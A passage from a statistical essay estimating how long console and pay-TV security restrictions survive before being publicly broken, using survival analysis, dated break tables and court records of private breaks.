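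Both calculations treat the failures as independent, and Bernstein warns that they were not. Four of the selected systems shared a mathematical basis and failed together. If those four count as one system with one failure, the usual test gives about 13 percent, which is no longer significant. The evidence that NIST chose worse than chance is therefore weak, but the high failure rates in all three groups are much harder to dismiss. The same caution applies to hardware, where several products may share a chip or an operating system.

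Even if the difference is real, it has two possible explanations. NIST may have preferred fast systems, which may be weaker, or its selection may have drawn more attackers to the systems it chose. Bernstein does not decide between them. Applied to hardware, the second explanation means that an unbroken device may simply be one that few people tried to break.

Bernstein also compared his classification of the round-1 breaks with another published list and looked into all 14 discrepancies, a practice worth copying. Some discrepancies came from errors in the other list or its sources. Others came from differences in scope, such as whether a patched system still counts as broken. Lists of console hacks also disagree because of differences in scope.

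### Consoles from 2000 to December 2026

A similar frame for consoles can include every home or handheld model that Nintendo, Sony or Microsoft first sold between 2000 and December 2026, if its hardware refuses software that the maker has not approved. Each model gets one row, regardless of later revisions. This rule gives 17 consoles, eight of which are in Steil's table. It excludes the Game Boy Advance of 2001, which accepted any cartridge that carried a copy of Nintendo's logo.

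The table below applies the coding rule to one forbidden use, running unauthorised programs. Modern consoles run each app in a sandbox, which limits what the app can access, so the rule needs one addition. A hack that stays inside the app or compartment it entered through counts as a partial bypass, not a break.

This addition matters most for the Switch 2. The June 2025 exploit was partial. A July 2026 exploit worked on every version of the console's software but was also partial, because it "remains confined to an app sandbox" (Notebookcheck, *Switch 2*). On 22 October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid published ns2jb, made with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It let owners run homebrew and alter Switch 2 games (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*), but its changes were lost when the console was switched off (Harper, 2026, *Nintendo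 Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*).

Parreno added that ns2jb could not run copies of games and did not fully compromise the console. It still counts here because it let programs escape the app they started in. Nintendo's 10 November update blocked this escape after 19 days, according to a hacker whom Doolan quoted, but the console's first row still lists 16 months.

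The Xbox Series consoles are the hardest to classify. 3DTested's *Microsoft's ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by ‘Bliss’*, from March 2026, says that nobody had hacked the Xbox One's successors, but Prado mentions public work from 2024 that compromised the kernel, or core, of SystemOS on both the Xbox One and the Xbox Series. SystemOS runs the console's apps, while games run in a separate compartment, so the table lists the 2024 work as a partial bypass. For the Xbox One, the table lists the 2026 attack that Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes.

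| Console | First sale | First public break | Months | Source for the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | Mar 2000 | By Dec 2007 | At most 93 | Steil |
| GameCube | Sept 2001 | About Sept 2002 | 12 | Steil |
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | About Mar 2002 | 4 | Steil |
| Nintendo DS | Nov 2004 | About May 2005 | 6 | Steil |
| PlayStation Portable | Dec 2004 | About Feb 2005 | 2 | Steil |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Dec 2006 | 13 | Anonymous Hacker |
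| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Aug 2010 | 45 | GamesIndustry.biz |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | About Dec 2006 | 1 | Steil |
| Nintendo 3DS | Feb 2011 | By July 2016 | At most 65 | Doolan |
| PlayStation Vita | Dec 2011 | By Dec 2016 | At most 60 | General knowledge |
| Wii U | Nov 2012 | By Dec 2016 | At most 49 | General knowledge |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | By Dec 2016 | At most 37 | Prado for the break, general knowledge for the date |
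| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | Mar 2026 | 148 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Nintendo Switch | Mar 2017 | 2018 | 10 to 21 | Prado |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | By Dec 2022 | At most 25 | Prado for the break, general knowledge for the date |
| Xbox Series X and S | Nov 2020 | Unbroken at Mar 2026 | More than 64 | 3DTested |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | Oct 2026 | 16 | Doolan, Harper |

The dates in these rows vary a lot in reliability. Steil gave only a number of months, so the dates beside his name are the launch date plus that number. The 3DS entry is an upper bound. Hackers ran homebrew on the 3DS using an earlier version of the program that ns2jb needed, and Nintendo withdrew that version from sale in July 2016, but others may well have broken the console before that. The bounds for the Vita, Wii U, PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5 are based only on general knowledge of when hacking tools were in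 circulation, so precise estimates would first require a dated report for each console.

Sixteen of the 17 consoles have been hacked, so Steil's conclusion that popular locked systems get hacked holds for major consoles even when the unhacked ones are counted. No comparable sampling frame exists for pay-television cards, secure enclaves or mining limiters, so the same check cannot be made for them.

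The table gives less support to his impression that devices were falling faster. Of the seven consoles launched before 2010 with a time in the table, six fell within 13 months. Of the nine launched later, the Xbox One, Xbox Series and Switch 2 lasted longer than that, and none of the other six is certain to have fallen that quickly. Better dates for the 3DS, Vita, Wii U, PlayStation 4, Switch and PlayStation 5 could still change this comparison.

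The Xbox Series is the only console counted as unbroken, but whether the 2024 work on SystemOS counts as a break is a judgement. If it does, the Xbox Series lasted between 38 and 49 months, the Xbox One's time falls to between 122 and 133 months, and no console in the frame is unbroken. Under a stricter test that required full control, the Switch 2 would join the Xbox Series as unbroken at its last report, because ns2jb never took over the whole console.

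### A console with several reputations

An analyst could easily record the wrong status for the PlayStation 5. Prado describes two public exploits for the console, one of which defeated the hypervisor on early versions of its software. But a later article, *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026), said on 4 September 2026 that the console "might finally be getting jailbroken, six years after launch". An analyst relying on that article would record the PlayStation 5 as unbroken at 70 months.

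The two accounts are about different things. Parreno was writing about a promised hack for consoles with much newer software, up to version 13.60. A hack covering many versions did appear by the end of the month (Harper, 2026, *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here*). On 20 October, Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, described a video of an apparent kernel exploit on the latest version. A video alone fails the evidence test, so the latest version's row stays open. None of this changes the date of the console's first break, but a console whose owner always installed updates would have stayed locked for years after that date.

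### Cases that could go either way

Some consoles sold so badly that hardly anyone had a reason to attack them. The frame covers only three large makers, which leaves out most of these consoles, including the Gizmondo, a handheld from a small company that collapsed soon after the 2005 launch. This choice has a large effect on the unbroken share. Adding ten obscure consoles that nobody ever broke would raise it from 1 in 17 (6 percent) to 11 in 27 (41 percent).

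Such products belong in an estimate of how many restrictions ever fall, but they are little help in estimating how long a restriction lasts when capable people want to break it. Any rule for excluding them should be independent of the outcome, such as a minimum number of units sold. Removing a console because nobody bothered to hack it is too close to removing it because it is unbroken. All 17 consoles in the table sold millions, so a threshold of one million would not change the list.

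Hardware revisions also make it harder to decide what gets its own row. The 2018 break of the Switch exploited a flaw in a part of the chip that Nintendo could not update, and permanently opened every console with the original chip. Nintendo fixed the flaw in later hardware, so it seems natural to give the later version its own row. Prado reports that Microsoft likewise responded to the 2011 hardware attack on the Xbox 360 with new revisions.

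Makers often revise hardware because someone has broken its restrictions. If every revision gets a row, consoles broken early will tend to have more rows than consoles that held, and the length of the list will depend on the outcomes. Revisions also share most of their design, so they are no more independent than the four related cryptosystems that fell together. It is better to list models in the main table and revisions in a linked one, which an analyst can use to study how long a repaired design lasts.

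Some devices have no known status because nobody has reported breaking them or trying to. Even the Xbox Series entry rests largely on a passing remark in an article about another console. That entry should count the restriction as unbroken only until March 2026, the date of the last report that it held, rather than until December, when the frame ends. A search that finds no news of a break is weaker evidence that a restriction holds than an account from people who attacked the device and failed.

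For less famous products, it helps to record "unknown" as a separate status and calculate the unbroken share twice, counting the unknown restrictions first as broken and then as unbroken. Suppose a frame has 40 restrictions, of which 24 are broken, 6 have withstood known attempts and 10 are unknown. The unbroken share is 6/40, or 15 percent, if all 10 unknown restrictions are broken, and 16/40, or 40 percent, if none are. Dropping the unknown restrictions gives 6/30, or 20 percent, which looks more precise but assumes that they were broken as often as the others.

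## Estimating time to break when some restrictions never fell

A restriction that has not been broken has no known time to break, so it cannot be included in an ordinary average, but an estimate can still use its age.

### Averages from Steil's table

Steil's 2007 table, which he reprinted in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, lists 11 devices, excluding the PlayStation 2, which is marked with a question mark. Hackers had broken ten of the 11. The ten times to break total 53.5 months and average 5.35 months, counting the iPod's "under 12 months" as 12, the maximum.

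That average ignores the PlayStation 3, which had then been on sale for 13 months without a public break. The simplest way to include it is to assume a constant hazard, the same for every device at every age. The best estimate of the hazard is then the number of breaks divided by the total time during which a break could have happened, known as the exposure:

hazard = breaks / exposure = 10 / (53.5 + 13) = 0.15 a month

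The average time to break is the reciprocal, 66.5/10 or 6.65 months. The PlayStation 3 adds 13 months to the exposure but no break. With only ten breaks, the estimate is rough, and a standard 95 percent interval for the average runs from about 3.6 to 14 months.

Under this model's hazard of 0.15 a month, the PlayStation 3 would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting from its 13th month to its 48th, but Steil's 2010 table lists it as lasting "4 years". The next table shows how the average changes using that figure, and then after adding the Xbox One, which lasted about 148 months.

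| Data | Mean (months) | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten broken devices only | 5.35 | 3.5 |
| PlayStation 3 added as 13 unbroken months | 6.65, if the hazard is constant | 4 |
| PlayStation 3 added as broken at 48 months | 9.2 | 4 |
| Xbox One also added, at 148 months | 20.8 | 5 |

Including two consoles nearly quadruples the mean but moves the median by only six weeks. The median is also less sensitive to disputes about definitions. If the PlayStation 3 is recorded as lasting 12 months, the figure Steil preferred in December 2010, the mean falls from 9.2 to 6.0 months and the median stays at 4 months.

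Adding the Xbox One is itself selective, since it comes to mind only because it lasted so long. Someone who wanted the opposite result could add the Sega Dreamcast, which one of Steil's commenters wanted in the table because hackers had defeated it without modifying the hardware. Even if hackers had broken the Dreamcast on the day it launched, adding it would lower the mean only from 20.8 to 19.2. A time to break cannot be less than zero but has no upper limit, so one hand-picked survivor distorts the mean much more than one hand-picked failure.

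### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The sampling frame of 17 consoles avoids this kind of picking because it includes every model that met a fixed rule. Researchers usually estimate a survival function from such data with a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, which requires no assumption about the shape of the hazard.

The idea is to multiply together the chances of getting past each break. Let n be the number of consoles still unbroken and under observation just before a given age, and d the number that fall at that age. The share that gets past it is 1 − d/n, and the estimate of S(t) is the product of these shares for every age up to t:

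S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

A censored console counts in n until observation of it ends and then drops out without lowering S.

Seven of the 17 consoles have only a range of possible dates. The calculation below uses the latest date in each range, which makes restrictions appear to last as long as the data allow.

| Age in months | Console | Unbroken just before | S(t) after |
|---|---|---|---|
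| 1 | Wii | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2 | PlayStation Portable | 16 | 0.88 |
| 4 | Xbox | 15 | 0.82 |
| 6 | Nintendo DS | 14 | 0.76 |
| 12 | GameCube | 13 | 0.71 |
| 13 | Xbox 360 | 12 | 0.65 |
| 16 | Switch 2 | 11 | 0.59 |
| 21 (latest) | Nintendo Switch | 10 | 0.53 |
| 25 (latest) | PlayStation 5 | 9 | 0.47 |
| 37 (latest) | PlayStation 4 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 45 | PlayStation 3 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 49 (latest) | Wii U | 6 | 0.29 |
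| 60 (latest) | PlayStation Vita | 5 | 0.24 |
| 64 | Xbox Series, last seen unbroken | 4 | 0.24 |
| 65 (latest) | Nintendo 3DS | 3 | 0.16 |
| 93 (latest) | PlayStation 2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 148 | Xbox One | 1 | 0 |

Until month 64, the estimate S is the share of the 17 consoles that remain unbroken. The Xbox Series, still unbroken, then leaves the calculation. When the 3DS is broken a month later, it is one of three consoles left, so S drops by a third, from 0.24 to 0.16. In effect, because the Xbox Series's break time is unknown, the method divides its share of the estimate among those three consoles.

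The median is the age at which S first reaches 0.5 or less, here 25 months. The zero at the end of the curve means little, because a Kaplan-Meier curve always ends at zero when the case with the longest observed time is a break, whatever happens later to the Xbox Series.

Greenwood's formula gives the sampling error, which is the error that comes from having only 17 consoles:

variance of S(t) = S(t)² × the sum of d / (n(n − d)) over all breaks up to t

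At 25 months the sum is 0.066 and S is 0.47, so the variance is 0.0147 and its square root, the standard error, is 0.12. The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which puts the share still unbroken between roughly 23 and 71 percent. The 95 percent interval for the median time to break is 12 to 60 months.

The uncertain dates matter at least as much. The table below gives the results of other ways of entering the seven consoles with inexact dates. The last row uses Bruce Turnbull's generalisation of the estimator, which spreads each of these consoles over its possible dates in the proportions that best fit all the data.

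| Treatment of the seven inexact dates | Median (months) | Unbroken after 2 years | Unbroken after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest possible | 25 | 53% | 24% |
| Middle of the range | 16 | 41% | 12% |
| Turnbull's method | 12 | 20% | 12% |
| Earliest possible | 4 | 18% | 12% |

The earliest dates are unrealistic because they put six breaks on launch day. Turnbull's method also tends to estimate breaks too early, because most of the exactly dated consoles were broken within 16 months and the method assumes that the others behaved similarly. The poorly dated consoles are mostly later ones, so they may have been harder to break. Dated reports for those seven consoles would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the statistics.

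Still, the data in the table make it very unlikely that the median time to break for a major console exceeds five years, even if every doubtful date is resolved in the makers' favour. Such restrictions also seem unlikely to fall within days as a rule, because nine of the 17 certainly lasted at least four months. The intervals treat the consoles as independent, but consoles from one maker often share parts of their design, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

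The curve is steep at first and then flattens, but this doesn't show that restrictions become safer with age, because a mixture of weak and strong designs would produce the same shape. Suppose half of all restrictions have a hazard of 20 percent a month and the other half 1 percent. The pooled hazard starts at 10.5 percent. After a year, nearly all the weak ones have been broken and the pooled hazard is down to 2.4 percent, even though no individual restriction has become safer. Surviving a year is good evidence that a restriction was one of the strong ones from the start.

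### The Xbox One

For most of its life, the Xbox One was the standard example of a console that nobody could hack. Microsoft launched it in November 2013, after pirates had hacked both of its earlier consoles. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes a design in which Microsoft could replace nearly everything an attacker might compromise, except for a small piece of start-up code fixed permanently in the chip. Microsoft protected each layer of software separately and kept changing the keys, so breaking one version did not break the next.

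Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the design, said in his conference talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) that people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without a hack that allowed piracy or cheating. He concluded that the old trend had "come to an end". Hackers were running their own programs on the PlayStation 4 by the end of 2016, so his claim about that console depends on counting only piracy and cheating. Chen's staff profile at Microsoft makes the same claim for the Xbox One and calls its record unique.

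The partial bypass of 2024, which gave users control of the app compartment on both the Xbox One and the Xbox Series, does not count as a break. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the bypass's developers said it wasn't a jailbreak, because Microsoft's developer mode already gave users control of that compartment. By mid-August Microsoft had fixed the flaw and withdrawn the app that the exploit needed, according to Xbox One Research (2024). Counting the bypass as a break would shorten the tail of the survival curve but leave the median at 25 months, since both consoles had already lasted longer than that.

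In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a full break of the Xbox One at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse. TechSpot (2026) called it the first public and reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The attack reaches every layer of the system, and Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update because it is in the permanent start-up code. According to Pure Xbox (2026), the attack is very difficult, requires several hardware modifications, and works only on the 2013 model. The later Xbox One S and Xbox One X, on sale from 2016 and 2017, therefore remain right-censored at about 115 and 100 months.

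The Xbox Series had replaced the Xbox One as Microsoft's main console in November 2020, seven years after the Xbox One launched and more than five years before the break. A company that wants to protect game sales may be satisfied with a restriction that outlasts the period in which most games are sold, so the Xbox One probably succeeded by Microsoft's commercial standard. But for someone who needs the restriction to hold as long as the hardware works, it failed at 12.3 years, at least on the original model.

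It is also unclear how hard anyone had tried to break the Xbox One. Its developer mode let owners run certain apps of their own, including emulators for older games, and Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) noted that parts of the hacking community saw little need for a break. This fits Steil's theory that a permitted way to run homebrew removes much of the motive to break a console. It is a weak test of the theory, though, because the Xbox One also had much better security than the consoles before it, and the two effects can't be separated with one console.

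### What years without a break can exclude

In 2019 Chen had six years of records with no breaks. The constant-hazard formula would put the hazard at 0/6, or zero, which is absurd as a forecast because it implies a break will never happen. It is more useful to calculate the highest hazard that is still reasonably compatible with six years without a break.

With a constant hazard of λ a year, the probability of getting through T years without a break is e^(−λT). This falls to 5 percent when

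λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

Any higher hazard would have had a more than 95 percent chance of producing a break by then, so a record with no breaks rules it out at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Time without a break | Hazards excluded, per year | Shortest average lifetime still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Above 3.0 | 4 months |
| 5.3 years (Xbox Series, March 2026) | Above 0.56 | 1.8 years |
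| 6 years (Xbox One, 2019) | Above 0.50 | 2 years |
| 12.3 years (Xbox One, just before the break) | Above 0.24 | 4.1 years |
| 30 years | Above 0.10 | 10 years |

The times in the last column are surprisingly short. After 12.3 years without a break, a hazard of 0.24 a year was still consistent with the data, which would mean a 22 percent chance of a break in the next 12 months and only a 30 percent chance of lasting another five years. Chen's six years were an impressive record for a console, but they were weak evidence that the trend had ended, because they were also compatible with an average lifetime of two years.

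Observing the break adds little precision. One break in 12.3 years gives an estimated hazard of 0.08 a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.002 to 0.30. The corresponding average lifetime ranges from three years to nearly 500.

Even the modest bound of 0.24 is too low if someone picked the Xbox One because it had lasted. Thirteen of the 17 consoles went on sale early enough to have reached 12.3 years by March 2026. If all 13 had a hazard of 0.24 a year, the chance that at least one would last that long is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49 percent. If an analyst looks at all 13 and reports only the longest-lived, its clean record excludes only hazards above about 0.45 a year.

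Adding together the years that several products have gone unbroken tightens the bound. Ten restrictions that have each held for three years provide 30 years of exposure, enough to exclude hazards above 0.10 a year. But this works only if the ten have similar hazards and can fail independently. If they share a chip, one flaw could open all of them, and the 30 years might provide little more evidence than three years of a single product.

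The bound also applies to next year only if the hazard stays the same, and there are signs that it is changing for consoles. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, described the old pattern: hackers spent months looking for a new flaw after each fix, and owners who had updated had to wait. The PlayStation 5 exploit released around the end of September 2026 worked on software that Sony had issued only in July. Hawking suspected that AI coding assistants were involved but had no evidence from the hackers. The evidence of AI involvement is stronger for the Switch 2, which Hajhamid broke in October with help from Codex. If such tools have raised the hazard, years without a break from before they existed are poor evidence about future years.

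### When observation ends for a reason

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a censored restriction had the same chance of being broken later as the others that had survived to that age. This assumption is reasonable if observation ends for a reason unrelated to that chance, such as the date an analyst wrote a paper. It fails if observation ends, or attackers' effort changes, for reasons connected with how likely a break was. Statisticians call this informative censoring.

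Retirement is one example. When a company stops selling a product, fewer people own one and a hack earns less money or attention. Attackers lose interest, and so do the journalists and analysts who would have recorded their success. The restriction then enters the data as unbroken at the product's age when sales ended, although its hazard after that may be close to zero.

Age can also make a device more likely to be broken. Old devices become cheap, so people can afford to ruin a few of them, and hobbyists find new uses for them. A commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* predicted in 2010 that people would rush to turn the PlayStation 3 into a media centre once a successor arrived and the price dropped to $120. The maker may also have stopped fixing flaws. A long unbroken record can itself attract attackers, as Thinkst's abstract suggests when it says that "unhackable" starts to sound like a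 challenge.

In an invented example, hackers break 20 of 40 restrictions in the first five years. Makers then withdraw 10 of the remaining 20 from sale, and nobody follows those any further. Hackers break 5 of the 10 still on sale over the next five years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still unbroken at ten years is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, because the method assumes that half of the withdrawn products would have been broken too. If none of them would have been, because attackers had lost interest, the true share is 15/40, or 37.5 percent. If all of them would have been, perhaps because makers withdrew the products they knew to be weak, it is 5/40, or 12.5 percent. No one could tell from the data alone which case holds, even with a larger sample.

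How to treat a retired product that nobody attacks depends on the question, as it does for consoles that sold too badly to attract hackers. In an estimate of how many restrictions people ever break, the product counts as a survivor. In an estimate of how long a restriction holds under continued attack, time after the attackers have left should not count as exposure. A government that relies on a restriction needs the second estimate, but the historical record seldom shows when serious attempts began or ended.

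An analyst who stopped following each console when its successor went on sale would have recorded the Xbox One as unbroken at 84 months and missed the later break. One who kept counting until 2026 would have 148 months of exposure, but for an unknown share of that time, hardly anyone was trying to break it.

The latest report that the Xbox Series was unbroken came from coverage of the Xbox One's break. According to TechSpot, Microsoft's newer systems inherited their security from the same line of designs. The public break of the Xbox One may therefore help attackers break the Xbox Series, which probably faces a higher hazard from March 2026 onward than an ordinary console of the same age. The Kaplan-Meier calculation cannot account for this.

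### Restrictions that may never fall

Some restrictions may stay unbroken for good, either because the design is sound or because nobody will ever care enough. Let π be the share of such restrictions and S₀(t) the survival function of the rest. The overall survival function is then

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)

The survival curve levels off at π and never reaches zero. Medical statisticians call this a cure model because they first used it for diseases from which some patients recover completely.

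Estimating π is hard because a level stretch at the end of a survival curve may mean that the remaining restrictions will never fall, or that they fall slowly and nobody has watched for long enough. Imagine 100 restrictions, 60 of which hackers break quickly. If the other 40 can never fall, all 40 will remain after five years, but if each has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, about 36 will remain. That difference is smaller than the sampling error. After 30 years, the numbers would be 40 and 22.

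The console data contained such a level stretch. A curve drawn in February 2026, with each doubtful date set to its latest possible value, would have stayed at 8 percent after month 93. The Xbox One was the only console still under observation at those ages, and the curve dropped to zero after Gaasedelen's talk a month later.

This possibility is another reason to prefer medians. If even a small share of restrictions never falls, the true mean is infinite, and any finite mean depends on when observation ended. With the latest possible dates, the area under the console curve gives a mean of 41 months. If the Xbox One had gone unbroken for another ten years, the mean would have been 51 months, but the median would still have been 25.

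When more than half the restrictions in a group are unbroken, we can only put a lower bound on the median time to break. The median may also matter less than early failures to somebody who relies on a single restriction. In the same console data, more than a tenth of the restrictions had fallen within two months under every choice of dates.

When a mean is needed, as in a budget, calculating it over a fixed period is safer. Consoles stayed unbroken for an average of 31 months of their first five years with the latest possible dates, and about 13 months with the earliest. This figure, called a restricted mean, does not depend on what happens after the fifth year.

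### A parallel from cryptography

Cryptographers have a similar problem with the mathematical assumptions behind their systems. In *GAUGE*, Gupta and Rana (2026) compiled a chronology, CryChron, that includes 22 of these assumptions. Each is a particular scheme or hard problem, dated from its introduction. By their count, researchers had broken 10 by 2025, at ages from 6 to 22 years. The other 12 remained unbroken, at ages from 7 to about 50 years.

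Gupta and Rana applied the Kaplan-Meier method to all 22 together and found that estimated survival first dropped below 50 percent at 22 years, when it was 44.6 percent. They obtained a 95 percent interval of 26 to 77 percent by repeating the calculation on thousands of random samples drawn from their data. So the true share of assumptions still unbroken at 22 years, their reported halfway point, could be anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters.

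The paper lists every birth date and age, which is rare for data of this kind, so the result can be checked. Recalculating from them gives exactly the published survival estimate. But the 0.0758 reported as the Greenwood variance is only the sum in the formula, before multiplication by S². The variance is 0.015, which gives a standard error of 0.12.

One of the ages also looks wrong. CryChron lists NTRUSign, a 2003 signature scheme, as broken at 13 years, but the attack it cites appeared in 2012, when the scheme was nine. Correcting this leaves the 50 percent crossing at 22 years. The definition of "broken" affects the crossing more. SHA-1, a function that computes short fingerprints of files, counts as broken in 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers had already published a method for finding such a pair faster than trial and error in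 2005, though nobody could yet afford to run it. Using the earlier date moves the crossing to 17 years.

The pooled curve also mixes very different families. Gupta and Rana record no breaks in several of them, including the factoring problem behind the RSA cryptosystem, so those families have no median. Among the six assumptions older than 22 years, the survivors have together gone a further 106 years without a break. If they failed independently, the rule of three would exclude hazards above about 0.03 a year, but their failures are not independent, because a large quantum computer would break RSA and the two discrete-logarithm problems on the list at the same time.

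Gupta and Rana acknowledge that breaks tend to cluster, because one new technique can break several related schemes, and that ten breaks are enough to demonstrate the method but too few for firm conclusions. They also chose the 22 entries themselves, without a rule like the one behind Bernstein's 69 submissions, so famous assumptions may be overrepresented. The 22-year figure should not be applied to hardware, because a console can fail through a manufacturing flaw or a programming mistake even when its underlying mathematics is sound. The PlayStation 3 was broken because Sony misused a signature scheme that nobody had broken.

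## Looking for breaks that were kept private

In the console data, each time to break ends on the date a break became public. If somebody had already broken the restriction in private, it failed earlier than the data show. The disclosure lag is the time between the first private break and the first public one. The lag was at least 44 days for the Xbox 360, where the people who discovered the attack had it working before they demonstrated it.

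Let F be the date of the first private break and P the date of the first public one, so that the lag is P − F. An analyst rarely knows F and usually has only E, the earliest date at which some document or witness places a private break. Since E can't be earlier than F, the lag is at least P − E. But an analyst who misses an early public break will set P too late, which lengthens the estimated lag.

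Evidence for E comes from lawsuits, rival groups that found the same flaw, leaked company documents, and researchers who describe their work years later. These sources differ a lot in reliability, and even a single court file can contain facts that both sides admit alongside accusations that nobody tested.

### EchoStar's cards

A competitor was responsible for the best-documented private break of a pay-television card. NDS Group, controlled by Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, made the cards for the American broadcaster DirecTV. EchoStar, DirecTV's main rival, got its cards from NagraStar, which it partly owned. Piracy of NDS's cards was so widespread in the late 1990s that DirecTV considered switching to NagraStar.

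Two NDS employees reverse-engineered an EchoStar card and wrote a report on its weaknesses, according to *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2008). *Rupert Murdoch Firm Goes on Trial for Alleged Tech Sabotage* (Zetter, 2008) dates their success to late 1997, after about six months of work. NDS's engineers confirmed at trial that they had found the weakness, according to Next TV's *Judge Temporarily Halts Echostar-NDS Group Trial, Admonishes CEO*. They said they had wanted to learn how to protect their own products and denied leaking anything.

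The private break has therefore been admitted, although its date comes from a press report. NagraStar did not hear that someone had hacked its cards until late 1998, when DirecTV's staff mentioned it at a meeting about changing suppliers.

In December 2000 an unknown person using an alias posted a method for reverse-engineering the card on the internet. EchoStar spent $94.6 million replacing its cards and sued NDS in 2003. It alleged that a hacker on NDS's payroll had posted the method, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Piracy Trial Against Murdoch Unit Kicks Off*. The hacker and NDS both denied it.

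After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury found that NDS was not responsible for the posting. It held the company liable only for a test in November 2000, in which the same hacker had tried out a piracy method he had read about online and received EchoStar's signal without permission. The jury put the actual damage at $45.69. The Ninth Circuit concluded in *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010) that such a small sum could only mean the jury had rejected EchoStar's main theory. It ordered EchoStar to pay $17.9 million towards NDS's legal fees, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California confirmed this in its *Amended Final Judgment* in February 2012.

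The length of the lag depends on which event counts as the public break. The lag is about three years if it runs from late 1997 to the December 2000 posting, but pirates were probably selling working cards well before then. EchoStar argued that counterfeit cards flooded the market in 1998 and 1999, which would reduce the lag to roughly a year at most. Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates' Booty* reports that EchoStar also claimed information had reached pirate websites within days of NDS completing its report.

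NDS's lawyers argued that pirates had not needed NDS. They told the jury that information on hacking EchoStar had been online since 1996, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*, and that EchoStar had warned investors in the late 1990s that it might have to replace its cards. If the 1996 information was enough to make a working card, the pirates were ahead of NDS and there was no lag. If it only described weaknesses, NDS may still have been first.

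The verdict does not settle this chronology, because the jury had to decide whether NDS had broken particular laws, and the federal provisions covered only conduct from June or October 2000 onward. The parties' own dates are not neutral either, since EchoStar needed the December 2000 posting to look decisive and NDS needed it to look redundant.

### Canal+

The French broadcaster Canal+ had sued NDS over a similar accusation in March 2002. *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (Chenoweth, 2002) describes the file at the centre of the case, which contained code from a Canal+ card and appeared on a Canadian piracy website on 26 March 1999. Counterfeit cards spread through Italy later that year, but Canal+ did not trace them to the file until mid-2001. Next TV's *Canal+ and NDS in Countersuits* reports that Canal+ accused NDS engineers in Israel of setting out to break the card in 1998.

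Much of the evidence came from Oliver Kömmerling, an expert on reverse-engineering smart cards who had trained the NDS engineers. He swore in an affidavit that in early 1999 he had received a summary of Canal+ code that NDS's laboratory had extracted from a card, and that he later recognised the file on the website as the same code. He also said that NDS employees had told him where the website got it, so his evidence about the leak was secondhand. NDS owned 40 percent of his consultancy, so he had a commercial reason to stay silent, which makes his account more credible.

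NDS denied the claims. Its chief executive said pirates had targeted the card in early 1998 and succeeded without anyone's help, according to Pinsent Masons' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*. He added that any smart card can be hacked if it stays in use long enough, and that NDS therefore replaced its own cards periodically.

No court weighed these accounts. Canal+ dropped the suit after its parent company sold Telepiu, an Italian broadcaster, to News Corporation and Telecom Italia, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit*. If Kömmerling was right, the lag was at least a few weeks, and it could have been almost 15 months if the engineers succeeded at the start of 1998. Under NDS's account, there was no private break by NDS, though the pirates may have had one of their own.

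### Evidence of wider practice

According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Permanent Injunction* in the EchoStar case, both sides had admitted to testing pirate equipment on a competitor's signal and indicated that such testing was pervasive in satellite security. Testing a pirate's method takes much less effort than breaking a card from scratch, but the practice suggests that security companies often knew of working breaks that they did not announce.

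Criminal cases can reveal attempts to break a restriction as well as successes. In one document, the U.S. Department of Justice described how a seller of satellite receivers and his associates decided to hire hackers to break a newer EchoStar encryption system so that he could keep selling his receivers. Such records are valuable because failed private attempts normally leave no trace, and without records of them nobody can tell how much effort a restriction withstood.

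### Rival discoverers of the Switch flaw

The Nintendo Switch ran on Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip, whose permanent start-up code contained the flaw behind the console's 2018 break. The fail0verflow group had already found the flaw and reported it to Google, because Android devices often used Tegra chips. The group planned to publish after 90 days, on 25 April 2018, according to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, but someone else published the flaw two days earlier. So fail0verflow knew about the flaw by 25 January, at least 88 days before the public break.

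Kate Temkin, who worked on a separate Switch hacking project called ReSwitched, also had it. She had agreed with Nvidia to withhold the details until 15 June unless another group disclosed them first, and she released everything once that happened, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*. A third group, Team Xecuter, was preparing a product to sell that used the same flaw or a very similar one. fail0verflow had feared that "a certain piracy modchip team" would act first. (A modchip is an add-on that defeats a console's restrictions.)

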